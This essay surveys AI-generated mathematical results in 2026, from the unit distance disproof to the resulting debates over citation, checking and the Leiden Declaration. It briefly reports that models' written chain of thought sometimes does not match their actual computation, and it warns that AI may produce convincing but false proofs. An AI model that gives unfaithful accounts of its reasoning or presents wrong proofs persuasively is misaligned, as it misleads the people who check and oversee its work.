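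The rerun by Google researchers in September shows how much persistence can achieve. Their system, *Stellar Colosseum*, ran offline on Gemini 3.1 Pro and produced a 22-page draft based on towers of fields and on units, which are whole numbers of a field whose inverses are also whole numbers. The draft has the same central design as OpenAI's solution, and its target is a bound of n^(1+ε) with an explicit ε. The Google paper describes this as a rediscovery of the strategy and doesn't report that anyone checked the whole draft.

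The underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not especially strong. On a benchmark of 300 research-level theorems in computer science, it proved 30 per cent by itself and 54 per cent within the system. The system generates many strategies, has critics look for flaws in each one, and records why an approach failed and when a variant might still work. It also has instructions to keep a concrete, repairable strategy unless the core mechanism has been shown to fail, which stops it from abandoning an idea merely because it looks daunting.

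The rerun is better evidence about machines than about people, but it supports part of Wood's argument. A moderately capable model found the design when it had enough attempts and a good record of its failures. Nine experts working together would also have criticised one another's ideas and remembered what went wrong. They would have made fewer attempts but judged each one much better.

Wood's "would have" is still too confident. A group this strong had a good chance of finding a counterexample, perhaps better than even over a few months, but she gives them only about as long as they spent on the AI's solution. OpenAI could have tested her claim by telling the nine only that the conjecture was false and waiting a week or two before showing them the proof. Nobody can run that test now, because everyone qualified knows the answer. Her other point, that nobody would have assembled the group,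 is much harder to dispute.

### Sawin's exponent

People moved fast once they had the proof. Sawin's paper grew out of the weekend he spent with the proof and came out on the day of the announcement. He asked how he would carry out each step efficiently and changed almost all of them. He didn't consider these changes corrections, because the model had only needed to show that some ε above zero exists.

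Sawin proves that n points can have at least n^1.014114/C unit distances for arbitrarily large n, where C is a constant. His biggest improvement came from using smaller primes. The original proof used only primes that split completely in every field of the tower, and the smallest such primes are usually very large. Sawin allowed primes to split only partially, so he could use 22 primes, from 2 to 179, which add far fewer points for the partners they provide. He also allowed 13 primes, from 3 to 43, to have repeated factors. This is just enough for the Golod–Shafarevich theorem to guarantee an endless tower, because the theorem requires 36 to be at most 12²/4, which equals 36.

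The factor n^0.014 by itself reaches 2 at a few times 10^21 points. But the constant C in Sawin's formula is about 2·10^17, so the theorem guarantees more than n unit distances only when n has over 1,200 digits.

Sawin pointed out that he had not optimised his parameters very carefully and suggested a computer search. A day later, *Improving the lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) used GPT-5.5 Pro to raise the exponent to 1.03172. In June, Emmerich's *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) turned the search into an open-source program, which reproduced Sawin's result and then verified better parameters. By 3 July the record was 1.03583, according to Tao. With that exponent, the factor n^0.03583 reaches 2 at about 250 million points.

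These searches can't close the gap to the upper bound of n^(4/3). In reply to a question from Bloom, Sawin proved that his form of the argument can't give an exponent above about 1.243, whatever fields and primes are chosen. The true exponent could be higher, but proving that would require improving the argument itself.

### The sum-product conjecture

Sawin and Bloom then used the same idea on another of Erdős's conjectures, which concerns how many different sums and products you can get from two members of a finite set of numbers A. The numbers from 1 to 10 give only 19 sums but 42 products, while the powers of 2 from 1 to 512 give 55 sums but only 19 products. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that the two counts can't both be small. If A has n members, at least one count should be at least n^(2−o(1)), which is nearly as large as possible.

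On 27 May, a week after OpenAI's announcement, Bloom and colleagues showed that this is false for real numbers. Schildkraut (2026), one of the four authors, said in the announcement of a talk at Stanford the next day that OpenAI's disproof had inspired their construction. The construction uses fields whose degree grows roughly like log n.

Bloom (2026), in *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*, uses a simpler puzzle to explain what the two disproofs have in common. The set {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14} has 26 distinct sums and 25 distinct differences. If you form all lists of d numbers from the set, and add and subtract them entry by entry, you get 26^d sums and 25^d differences. The number of sums is then the number of differences raised to the power 1.012, however large d is, so a small constant advantage has become a fixed gain in the exponent.

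In the unit distance and sum-product problems, you can't move to a space with more dimensions, because the points have to stay in the plane and the numbers on the real line. But the whole numbers of a number field of degree d behave like points in a d-dimensional space, while each is still an ordinary real or complex number. The small advantage can grow with d, provided the losses don't grow faster.

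Bloom wrote the post for the person he had been a month earlier, when he didn't know much algebraic number theory. He had said that one reason people missed the counterexample was that finding it required familiarity with class field theory. Bloom, a specialist in combinatorics, evidently learned enough within weeks to help use the method, once he knew it was worth learning and had Sawin as a co-author. This gives some support to Wood, who thinks people lacked reasons to look rather than ability.

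AI systems found disproofs too. *A Counterexample to the Erdős–Szemerédi n^(2−ε) Sum–Product Bound over ℝ*, a paper on Anthropic's website, starts with a box of whole numbers from a field of high degree and multiplies it by many units. The lists of sums and products then each have fewer than n^(2−0.00001) entries. In July, *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) described an agent that produced disproofs by itself, which the human author then checked. As with the unit distance problem, a publicly available model could find a disproof once others had shown that the conjecture was false.

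None of these constructions settles the original conjecture for whole numbers, and Bloom and colleagues point out that it may also hold in fields of bounded degree. In October, *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (2026) provided a counterpart to Sawin's calculation by showing that a single fixed field is not enough for this type of construction either.

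### Other problems, and Tsimerman's new job

Sawin had already considered two problems closer to the original in the companion paper, and found serious obstacles in both. One is the distinct distances problem, where the number field approach would use primes to rule out as many distances as possible. But a prime of norm 101 reduces the number of distances by only about 1 per cent, while in the unit distance problem it can double the number of partners. Making enough small primes behave as required would complicate the field so much that the losses would far outweigh the gain. The other problem, unit distances in three-dimensional space, raises a similar difficulty.

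The idea did carry over to the minimal distance problem, which concerns n points in a square, each with a line through it, and asks how far every point can stay from all the other lines. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) describes its author's original plan to use fields of high degree to achieve a distance of about n^(−4/5). GPT-5.6 Pro suggested a different lattice, which raised the distance to about n^(−2/3), the best possible. The author writes that this "decisive new idea" was entirely the model's.

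Some of the mathematicians who had judged such work from outside soon went to work for AI companies. Alon told Quanta Magazine that some first-rate mathematicians had left universities for these companies, partly for the money and partly because "maybe this is where the action now is". Tsimerman won the Fields Medal in July 2026, two months after he described how he had failed to find a counterexample. The same day, he announced that he was leaving academia to work for OpenAI.

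## Wood and Wang: citation, checking and the use of published work

Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard calls the disproof "a beautiful application of number theory", but she spends much of her section of the companion paper by Alon and colleagues on problems it raises for the profession, including missing citations and false proofs that look convincing. Victor Wang of Academia Sinica in Taiwan asks whether mathematicians ever agreed to supply AI companies with material. Neither doubts the result. Two weeks later, an international group raised many of the same concerns in a declaration that thousands of people have since signed.

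### What Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown

Wood writes that the literature contains closely related ideas that the AI's paper doesn't reference appropriately. She doesn't list the omissions, but says the companion paper mentions some of the earlier work. In the abstract, its nine authors attribute crucial ideas to three groups of mathematicians, "at least in retrospect". One group is Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna, who published *Cutting towers of number fields* in 2021.

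The disproof needs an infinite tower of fields in which certain primes split completely. The symmetries of a tower form a group, and for each prime that has no repeated factors in the tower, an element of this group (the Frobenius element) determines how the prime splits. The prime splits completely when its Frobenius element is trivial. You can therefore force a prime to split completely by adding a relation to the group that makes this element trivial, which cuts the tower down to the part where the prime splits completely. Adding too many relations may make the tower finite.

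The simple form of the Golod–Shafarevich theorem, with its limit of d²/4 relations for d generators, treats all relations equally. A sharper form uses each relation's depth, which is greater if the relation affects only fields high up in the tower. If the relations have depths k₁, k₂, …, the tower is infinite whenever 1 − dt + t^k₁ + t^k₂ + … is negative for some t between 0 and 1.

The simplified proof has d = 5 and at most six relations, each of depth 2 or more. At t = 5/12 the sum is at most 1 − 25/12 + 6·(25/144), which is about −0.042. Another relation of depth 2 would add 0.174, which could make the sum positive. But one relation at every depth from 5 upwards would add only 0.022 altogether, so the sum would stay negative even with infinitely many more relations. To find suitable primes, you repeatedly choose one that already splits completely in a large finite part of the tower.

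Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna used cuts like these to build infinite towers of fields with bounded complexity in which infinitely many primes split completely. According to Alon and colleagues, the model used a weaker version of their argument, with cuts only at a fixed depth. This gave only finitely many splitting primes, so the model had to balance their number against the complexity of the fields. With the full theorem, it could have fixed the complexity first and then chosen any number of splitting primes.

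How much the disproof owes to this paper is debatable. Theorems from the 1960s are enough to make finitely many primes split, and the nine authors describe that consequence as widely used. The model's harder route also suggests that it wasn't working directly from the 2021 theorem. Wang, however, thinks the chain of thought probably indicates that the model used the trio's work. It may have learned their technique without using their strongest result.

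### Citing what a model has read

Wood's argument doesn't depend on any single paper. Mathematicians are supposed to cite earlier work whose ideas influenced their own. If a person came up with the proof and left out closely related work, colleagues would assume that this person didn't know about it and had found the ideas independently. But a model is "in some sense 'familiar'" with all the previous work, so that charitable assumption doesn't fit.

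Training on a paper slightly changes a very large number of parameters, so neither the model nor its developers can reliably identify afterwards which papers led to a given step. A citation rule based on resemblance would be easier to follow than one based on influence. Whoever publishes an AI result would look for similar earlier work and cite it, whether or not the model had used it.

The companion paper shows that this is feasible, since its authors took about two weeks to connect the proof to earlier work on error-correcting codes, sphere packing and the counting of lattices. AI can also do part of the search. Alon and colleagues thank ChatGPT for finding a convenient reference for one of their bounds, and OpenAI's staff had used it the previous autumn to find forgotten solutions to Erdős problems. The company could have done a similar search before publishing the model's paper.

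Wood also expects people to write many papers using ideas that an AI suggested. These authors may not know where a suggestion came from, and could in good faith present a colleague's trick as new. Roman Sauer recognised his favorite trick in two of OpenAI's October solutions, but someone less familiar with it might have taken it for the model's invention. Wood asks mathematicians to agree on a rule for such cases, but doesn't propose one herself.

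### The failures behind a success

Wood also warns that people who see only the disproof don't see how often AI has produced supposed proofs that were false. Many mathematicians know about these failures from experience, but the public does not. She thinks it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and that her profession isn't prepared enough.

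This matters even if convincing errors are fairly rare. Suppose a model tries 1,000 problems and solves 90, about the proportion on which OpenAI's model made progress in October. If it writes a convincing but wrong proof for one in ten of the other 910, it will produce 91 of them, and a convincing proof will be slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The real rate of such errors could be much lower, but you can't work it out from the successes alone.

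In *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, Sloman (2026) reports that journal editors receive more AI proofs than they can vet. Daniel Litt told Gizmodo for *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* that AI mathematics startups rush to announce results without always checking them properly, but that the results are "mostly correct and also not very interesting". Editors probably see a different mix of proofs from the ones companies announce. A company has a reputation to protect and can pay people to check a proof, while editors also receive proofs from people who can't judge what their chatbot has written.

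The disproof was unusually easy to check. Wang points out that the complete argument takes only a few pages for a reader who has had one or two semesters of graduate algebraic number theory. He thinks checking it would have been trickier if it had been a bit longer, because people might have been less willing to spend time on the details.

Mathematicians who had not checked the proof had to rely on those who had. Xena (2026) recalls in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a blog post about computer-checked mathematics, that the announcement came with testimonies from mathematicians, "many of whom I knew and a few of whom I trusted". Nine experts read this proof, but most AI proofs will never have that many expert readers.

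### Computer-checked proofs

Wang was curious to see how formalization would progress alongside AI. To formalize a proof, someone writes it in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Because the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds, formalization is the most direct answer to Wood's fear that AI will fool people.

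Several groups applied formal verification to the disproof. Kim Morrison set the result as a challenge problem for Lean in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*. A repository by plby, *Erdos90*, contains a Lean proof based on the model's original argument and a version for the challenge. The company Logical Intelligence also reports, in *Aleph Prover*, that its AI system of that name formalized the disproof. The nine mathematicians were right that the proof is correct, and readers no longer have to rely on their judgment.

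People still need to check that the formal statement means what it should. The repository *erdos-unit-distance-comparator* makes this easier for Levent Alpöge's one-page disproof of the sharper form of the conjecture. A reader has to inspect only one file, which defines the number of unit distances and states the theorem. A separate program certifies that the proof establishes that exact statement from three standard axioms.

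Even a short formal statement can express the wrong conjecture. In Lean's main mathematical library, the default distance between two pairs of real numbers is the larger of the differences between their coordinates. With this distance, if half of the n points were on a vertical segment of length one and the other half on a parallel segment one unit to the right, every point on the left would be exactly one unit from every point on the right, which gives n²/4 unit distances. Lean would accept this as a disproof, but of a different and much easier conjecture. Morrison's version avoids the problem by specifying the ordinary Euclidean distance.

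Readers may also mistake which conjecture a proof refutes. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, the page for the formal version of Alpöge's argument, includes a note that its theorem is weaker than the one in Morrison's challenge. Someone who saw only that a computer had checked "the disproof" could easily miss the difference.

By the autumn, computers were doing much of the kind of checking that nine people had done in May. OpenAI had a computer-checked proof of local smoothing within a day, and mathematicians could accept the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis even though it was far too long to read. Length is therefore much less of an obstacle to checking than Wang had reason to think, but it still hinders understanding, which Wood also wanted mathematicians to preserve. A Lean proof can also be correct without crediting the people who first had its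 ideas.

### Wang's social contract

Wang thinks the "implicit social contract between mathematicians and AI companies" deserves more attention. He asks whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna considered, when writing their "beautiful papers", that an AI might one day use the papers to produce headline results with significant financial implications. He also asks whether everyone who makes their work freely available on arXiv, the online archive where mathematicians post papers, wants AI to have free access to it too.

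He leaves both questions open. Mathematicians have never owned their theorems, because copyright protects the wording of a paper and not the ideas in it. Companies have long used number theory to encrypt messages without paying the people who developed it. Authors could expect credit in return for publishing, which helps them get jobs and grants. If a company's model uses a theorem and the resulting paper doesn't cite it, the theorem's author gets neither payment nor credit. Wood's complaint about citation is therefore also about what mathematicians get in return for sharing their work.

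Closing the archive to AI would also have drawbacks. Large companies could pay for access more easily than universities or hobbyists, and many mathematicians use AI models themselves. Requiring citation would preserve more of the old arrangement.

### The Leiden Declaration

On 2 June 2026, thirteen days after OpenAI's announcement, 16 researchers published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology had convened the group, which included the mathematicians Bryna Kra and Michael Harris, the computer scientist Ursula Martin and the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame.

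They had started long before the disproof. Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*, an article in the Eindhoven university newspaper, traces the idea to a pub during a conference in Cambridge. About sixty researchers discussed AI and mathematics at a workshop in Leiden in September 2025, and Harris's blog, Silicon Reckoner (2026), first announced the drafting project that October. Ganapathy, another of the 16, describes eight months of work in a message to colleagues, *Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics*. OpenAI's result did not prompt the Declaration, but the drafters used it for promotion. In the press release, Ochigame gives the disproof as an example of AI-assisted work that raises "deep worries about closed access, inadequate attribution of related ideas" and a lack of transparency about the methods and resources used.

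The Leiden Declaration doesn't ask for a ban on AI. It raises the same concerns as Wood about plausible but wrong proofs and missing citations. On Wang's question, it says that many current models rely on data that companies obtained by exploiting licences that weren't written with AI in mind, or by violating copyright.

Their main requests, as Silicon Reckoner and Gizmodo report them, include these:

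- **Transparency:** Mathematicians should disclose how they use AI and follow the principles of open science. Collaborations with companies should meet the same standards as academic research.
- **Attribution:** Human authors should take responsibility for their work and make an effort to credit earlier ideas properly.
- **Review:** Journals and research organisations should develop policies on AI, and peer review should become stricter.

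They also want organisations to give mathematicians access to legal representation in negotiations with companies. They want governments to regulate the AI industry and fund public alternatives to commercial systems.

The disproof meets some of these standards. The Declaration says that understanding a proof should not require proprietary knowledge or equipment, and anyone with the right training can read this one. The disproof falls short on attribution, as Wood says, and on transparency, because outsiders could not use the model or learn from OpenAI's announcement how often it had failed.

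The International Mathematical Union endorsed the Declaration, and the Edinburgh Mathematical Society called it timely and important. More than 130 people had signed by publication, and 1,590 by 5 June. The highest count so far, 4,443, is on the Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* page.

### Who did not sign, and why

Timothy Gowers attended the workshop but didn't sign the declaration. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he explains that disagreement with the text was not really the reason, and sets out his own position instead. The mathematician John Baez encouraged others to sign, but in *The Leiden Declaration on AI in mathematics* (2026) he has a "minor nitpick" about a passage on how AI may disturb the system of incentives. A reader of the press release on Silicon Reckoner wondered whether finding flaws in plausible arguments and tracking down unattributed sources wasn't "the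 fun stuff". This work may be fun for a while, but editors who already have too many proofs to vet are unlikely to see it that way.

A more serious weakness is that the Declaration can't compel anyone. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, reads it as essentially an affirmation of norms that mathematicians have long held. The authors published the text only after reaching full consensus. Ochigame told Gizmodo that this had "tested everyone's patience", and it may have favoured principles that were already widely accepted. Such norms influence people who need their colleagues' good opinion, but an AI company can announce a theorem on its own website without a journal's acceptance.

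### Credit after June

The problem of attribution seems to have grown since. On 11 September, a few days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a statement called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, the medallists complain that companies rush to announce some AI solutions, leaving too little time to write them up properly, identify what is new and cite earlier work. They say this has led to serious problems of attribution and plagiarism, which is much stronger wording than Wood used in May.

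*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that the statement had over 7,000 signatures within a week, more than the highest count for the Leiden Declaration. The medallists had prepared it much faster than the Declaration. Terence Tao, one of the 25, conceded that they had no time for the same kind of wide consultation, according to Cornelißen's *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (2026). In the same week, mathematicians launched an Association for Human Mathematics. Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (2026) reports that it had been in preparation before the Navier–Stokes news.

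Gowers declined to sign this statement as well, mainly because one passage treats solving problems as only a tool for reaching conceptual understanding. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) replies that many good mathematicians, himself included, care about solving problems for its own sake. He discloses that OpenAI gives him free access to its Pro models and early access to some new ones, but has never paid him. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, objects in Proofs and Prompts that standards of proof and understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already accept arguments that no individual can fully absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups. That is a reasonable defence of proofs that are hard to understand, but it doesn't justify leaving out the references.

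No mathematical society or journal appears to have adopted a rule for citing work that an author knows only through a model. Many publishers require authors to disclose their use of AI and refuse to list a model as an author. These rules show readers which tool an author used, but not whose ideas the tool passed on. OpenAI disclosed that a model had produced the disproof, but Wood still had to ask for the missing references.

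## Scott Aaronson: "the possibly last days of human relevance"

Scott Aaronson saw the disproof as one of several AI results in a single week, and he asked where they were leading in his 27 May blog post, *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*. Some commenters left out the "possibly" and objected to a claim he hadn't made.

Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing. He holds a chair of computer science at the University of Texas at Austin and directs its Quantum Information Center (Aaronson, 2024). Lijie Chen, who gave the problem to OpenAI's model, is his former student. Aaronson worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024 and has since criticised many of the company's choices. When a reader asked about his finances, he said he had no investments in AI companies and no contracts or grants from them.

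### Fruit that people had missed

Aaronson grants that people hear little about the problems the model failed to solve, and that it was lucky with this one. Like Bloom, he notes that people had mostly tried to prove Erdős right, and that hardly any discrete geometers knew the algebraic number theory a counterexample required. So perhaps AI is "merely" picking "medium-hanging fruits" that people had missed for accidental reasons. Aaronson allows that this may be true "right now" (his emphasis).

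A discrete geometer who signs himself Dániel corrected one detail in the comments. He wrote that he had spent quite some time on the problem, looking only for a counterexample because a proof seemed hopeless, and he suspected that others had done the same. He said he had no chance because his algebra wasn't good enough. One comment can't show how many people searched, but the field's faith in Erdős may explain less of the delay than Bloom and Gowers thought, and the unfamiliar number theory may explain more.

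### The students in his office

Aaronson heard the news about an hour after it broke, from graduate students who came to his office. They were "morose" and wondered whether everything might soon be over for young scientists and mathematicians like themselves. He didn't know whether they were right, but felt he should report their reaction truthfully.

Some of his readers had similar worries. Sniffnoy, who does mathematics in their free time and has a large backlog of results to write up, feared that someone using AI would publish them first. Mathematicians in the same area usually know what the others are working on and can agree on how to share credit, but a language model isn't part of those conversations. Alex Fischer was sometimes glad to have switched to experimental work in the middle of a PhD, but wondered whether experimenters would end up doing the manual work for an AI that did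 the thinking.

### Four results in eight days

Aaronson posted a week after the disproof and reported three more results. In one of them, people had built on the AI's idea to disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The mathematician David Speyer commented that this result ought to make Aaronson think the last days of human relevance might go on a little longer.

Another came from Google DeepMind, where a team that included Aaronson's colleague Swarat Chaudhuri had used AlphaProof Nexus to solve nine more Erdős problems. Many of them were in additive combinatorics, which studies the patterns that appear when you add members of a set of numbers. The system had tried 353 open problems and failed on more than 97 per cent of them. But it wrote its proofs in Lean, so no expert had to read through the failures to find the nine successes.

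On the day of the post, Aaronson learned from the computer scientist Jelani Nelson that GPT-5.5 Pro had supplied a proof for a longstanding problem about electrical flows on graphs. A graph is a network of points joined by links. An electrical flow is the way current would spread through the graph if each link were a wire with some resistance and the current entered at one point and left at another. If two separate routes connect those points, with resistances of 1 and 2, two thirds of the current takes the first and one third takes the second. Computer scientists use such flows in fast algorithms for other network problems.

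None of these would have been as striking as the unit distance result, but together they made it harder to attribute that result to luck, because three AI systems had produced new proofs in three areas within eight days. One of the systems was already on sale to the public, and DeepMind had published its system's failure rate.

### The rollercoaster and the appeal

Aaronson concludes that we are "over the top of this particular rollercoaster", which will keep accelerating until it reaches the bottom, wherever that is. He doesn't know whether to hope or fear that AI will go on to resolve P versus NP, the central open question of his field. If it does, the role of human mathematicians might shrink to "deciding which questions we find interesting" and understanding AI models' answers.

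He then allows that AI may soon hit a wall, though the only reason he offers is a joke about the physicist Roger Penrose's theory that the mind depends on quantum effects in the brain. He thinks people will find out before long whether it does.

The post ends with an appeal to Chris Olah, who had just spoken at the presentation of Pope Leo's encyclical on AI. Olah leads the interpretability team at Anthropic, which studies the computations inside a model to work out how it arrives at its answers. With mock solemnity, Aaronson says he may soon have to live alongside entities that can prove the Riemann hypothesis after 30 seconds of thought, and begs Olah to understand them "well enough to cause them to be nice".

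A reader replied that Aaronson could join the work instead of leaving it to Olah. Aaronson answered that he already ran a group in Austin that tries to prove theorems about AI safety, but it had no special advantage at looking inside models. Another reader noted that Anthropic's interpretability researchers had found that models sometimes wrote down reasoning that didn't match what the models had computed. That is a reason to be cautious about the chain of thought that several of the nine commentators used to judge how the model had found the proof.

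### What his readers objected to

Hyman Rosen, who is retired, objected to the word "relevance". He said that most people can't prove advanced theorems or even understand them, yet don't feel irrelevant. He plays video games, reads, helped raise a son and is content. The computer scientist Boaz Barak similarly argued that relevance is in the eye of the beholder, and he believes the beholders will still be human. Aaronson answered that his children would always be relevant to him, but asked whether his students would still be relevant to employers.

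Rosen is right that a good life doesn't depend on being better than a machine at anything, but Aaronson means something different. The students in his office wanted jobs as researchers, and a university could stop hiring mathematicians without anyone's life losing its worth.

Other readers thought the problem wasn't serious mathematics. One asked whether a machine that beats Erdős at solving problems can also replace people like Alexander Grothendieck or David Hilbert, who built theories. Another listed recent inventions in arithmetic geometry and saw nothing comparable from AI. This is close to Litt's distinction between problems and programs, though Litt didn't use it to belittle the result. A mathematician who works in geometric analysis found AI superhuman at examples and counterexamples, and possibly at short lemmas, but poor at planning a whole proof.

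A commenter called Not Owl Sowa pointed out that the disproof relies on deep theories that number theorists had built since Carl Friedrich Gauss. The commenter said specialists in combinatorics had ignored those theories and were now "paying the price", while the rest of mathematics could use AI "as an amplifier rather than a replacement".

Some readers doubted that the AI had done the work. One repeated a claim that professional mathematicians had found the counterexample in a long transcript and written the proof themselves. Litt replied that this was false. As he understood it, the model had recognised that it had a proof and produced a perfectly understandable write-up, which he and his colleagues then checked, digested and simplified a little.

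### What the trend can answer

Aaronson replied in an endnote that he had taken it as obvious that people should look at least somewhat into the future, by comparing what AI could do four years ago with what it can do now and extrapolating. He asked whether anyone seriously doubted that AI would solve major open problems in algebraic geometry and, if so, "what exactly do they think the ceiling will be, and why?"

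Aaronson's forecast is a good answer to people who said that AI could solve only easy or neglected problems, because they were describing only the present. Companies' published success rates also support it. DeepMind's model solved 0.6 per cent of the open Erdős problems it tried in January, and AlphaProof Nexus solved 2.5 per cent in May. In October, OpenAI's model fully solved about 6 per cent of its problems, which came from most broad areas of mathematics and which Leech and colleagues describe as major. The problem lists and amounts of computation differ too much for these figures to establish a reliable trend, but the later problems were hardly easier.

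The trend is weaker evidence about how well AI will build theories, because it counts only solved problems. One reader, PeterM, guessed that AI might eventually gain an even larger lead in theory-building, because nearly all people are bad at finding the right framework. That is possible, but in May nobody had results to support it.

Not Owl Sowa was right about the past, since the model would have had nothing to apply without class field theory. But that doesn't mean mathematics will keep needing number theorists, because the model used their theory without consulting any of them. Pointing to a trend in AI's abilities can't answer Rosen's objection, because Rosen wasn't making a prediction about those abilities.

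In the comments, Aaronson took Not Owl Sowa to be predicting that AI would solve no significant problem in algebraic geometry within the next few years. Aaronson predicted that it would solve one, and that his critic would then explain why the problem wasn't truly fundamental. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture came less than eight weeks later. Not Owl Sowa had asked for something harder, Grothendieck's standard conjectures on algebraic cycles, and could fairly say that the Jacobian conjecture is much less hard. But Aaronson had said only "significant", and a well-known problem open since 1939 meets that description.

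### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions must stay smooth or could break down, for example by becoming infinitely fast at a point. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that such a breakdown can happen, and gave a Lean version of the proof.

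The company had started only a week before. According to Smithsonian magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem*, it had heard rumours that two of the Millennium problems had been solved. It later realised that the rumours were about Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had made significant progress on Navier–Stokes with help from language models. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. Williams reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution in November.

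This proof took a far more elaborate AI setup than the disproof in May. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* describes 10,000 AI agents working in teams, with OpenAI's researchers passing key ideas from one team to another. One researcher compared their role to that of a bumblebee carrying pollen. Aaronson hadn't mentioned this job when he described what would be left for people, but it may not last, since nearly all of OpenAI's October results came from a single agent with a single prompt.

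A week after the announcement, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Problems. He said that "the wild prophecies have come true" and complained about people who set a new test each time AI passes the last one.

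### Understanding the answers

In May, Aaronson saw understanding what AI found as the job left to mathematicians. Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians had not yet learned much from the solution.

OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving since about 2009. The conjecture concerns long lists of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns, modulo a prime. Under the conjecture, even if some choice of values satisfies 99 per cent of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1 per cent is as hard as the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Aaronson quotes Moshkovitz's first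 impression of the proof: "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics."

Moshkovitz spent most of the next few weeks on it, working with Subhash Khot (who had posed the conjecture), other specialists and GPT-6 Astra. According to Aaronson (2026), she lectured on it for three hours to nearly 200 people on 4 November. She explained where earlier attempts had got stuck and how a new code, a way of representing data with built-in redundancy, got past the obstacle, but she didn't reach the analysis that shows why the code works. Some of the best people in the field had spent about a month on this result, one of 372.

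That same week a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced that it had used an internal Claude model to prove a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The conjecture implies that quantum computers have no very large advantage for yes-or-no questions about random data, as measured by how much of the data they must look at. Aaronson was awestruck, and satisfied to have been right. He was also disappointed that people hadn't proved it first, since he thought they very likely would have with some more years. And he was tired from results arriving faster than anyone could digest them. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford had already written a clear exposition of the proof, so people can digest a result quickly when its proof is short enough and experts want to read it.

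### The Riemann hypothesis

Aaronson writes that someone at a dinner on the evening of 19 November asked him how long AI would take to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and suggested several more years. Aaronson advised against being sure of such things. He woke the next morning to Alpöge's announcement.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts strongly against the idea that AI was only solving easy problems that people had overlooked. People had named that problem in advance, including Aaronson in his appeal to Olah. The unit distance result was weaker evidence, because a sceptic could say that there are thousands of open problems and that people hear about the ones that turn out to be easy for AI. Yudkowsky added that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035. His post is quoted in *Claude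 and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

It is also the hardest case for Aaronson's idea that people will understand the answers. He thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which will probably take years, and he wonders how many more such results will have arrived by then.

### VP ≠ VNP and the wine

Three days later, on 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s. The conjecture compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of products that take one number from each row and column, but half of the products in the determinant get a minus sign.

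The signs make the determinant much easier to calculate by allowing shortcuts that cancel most of the work. A table with 100 rows takes a few hundred thousand multiplications. The best known methods for the permanent of a table with n rows need about 2^n steps, which is more than 10^30 for 100 rows. Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications could compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's lower bound as 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c. This equals n^(c(log n)^(1/3)), whose exponent grows without limit, but very slowly. The bound eventually passes n², n¹⁰ and every other fixed power of n, but stays far below 2^n.

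In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson, who hardly drinks, explains the result and why it led him to drink wine. Computer scientists had long regarded VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. For example, suppose you want to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. You can easily check a proposed group, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group. Nearly everyone believes that P ≠ NP, meaning that for some such problems no quick method exists.

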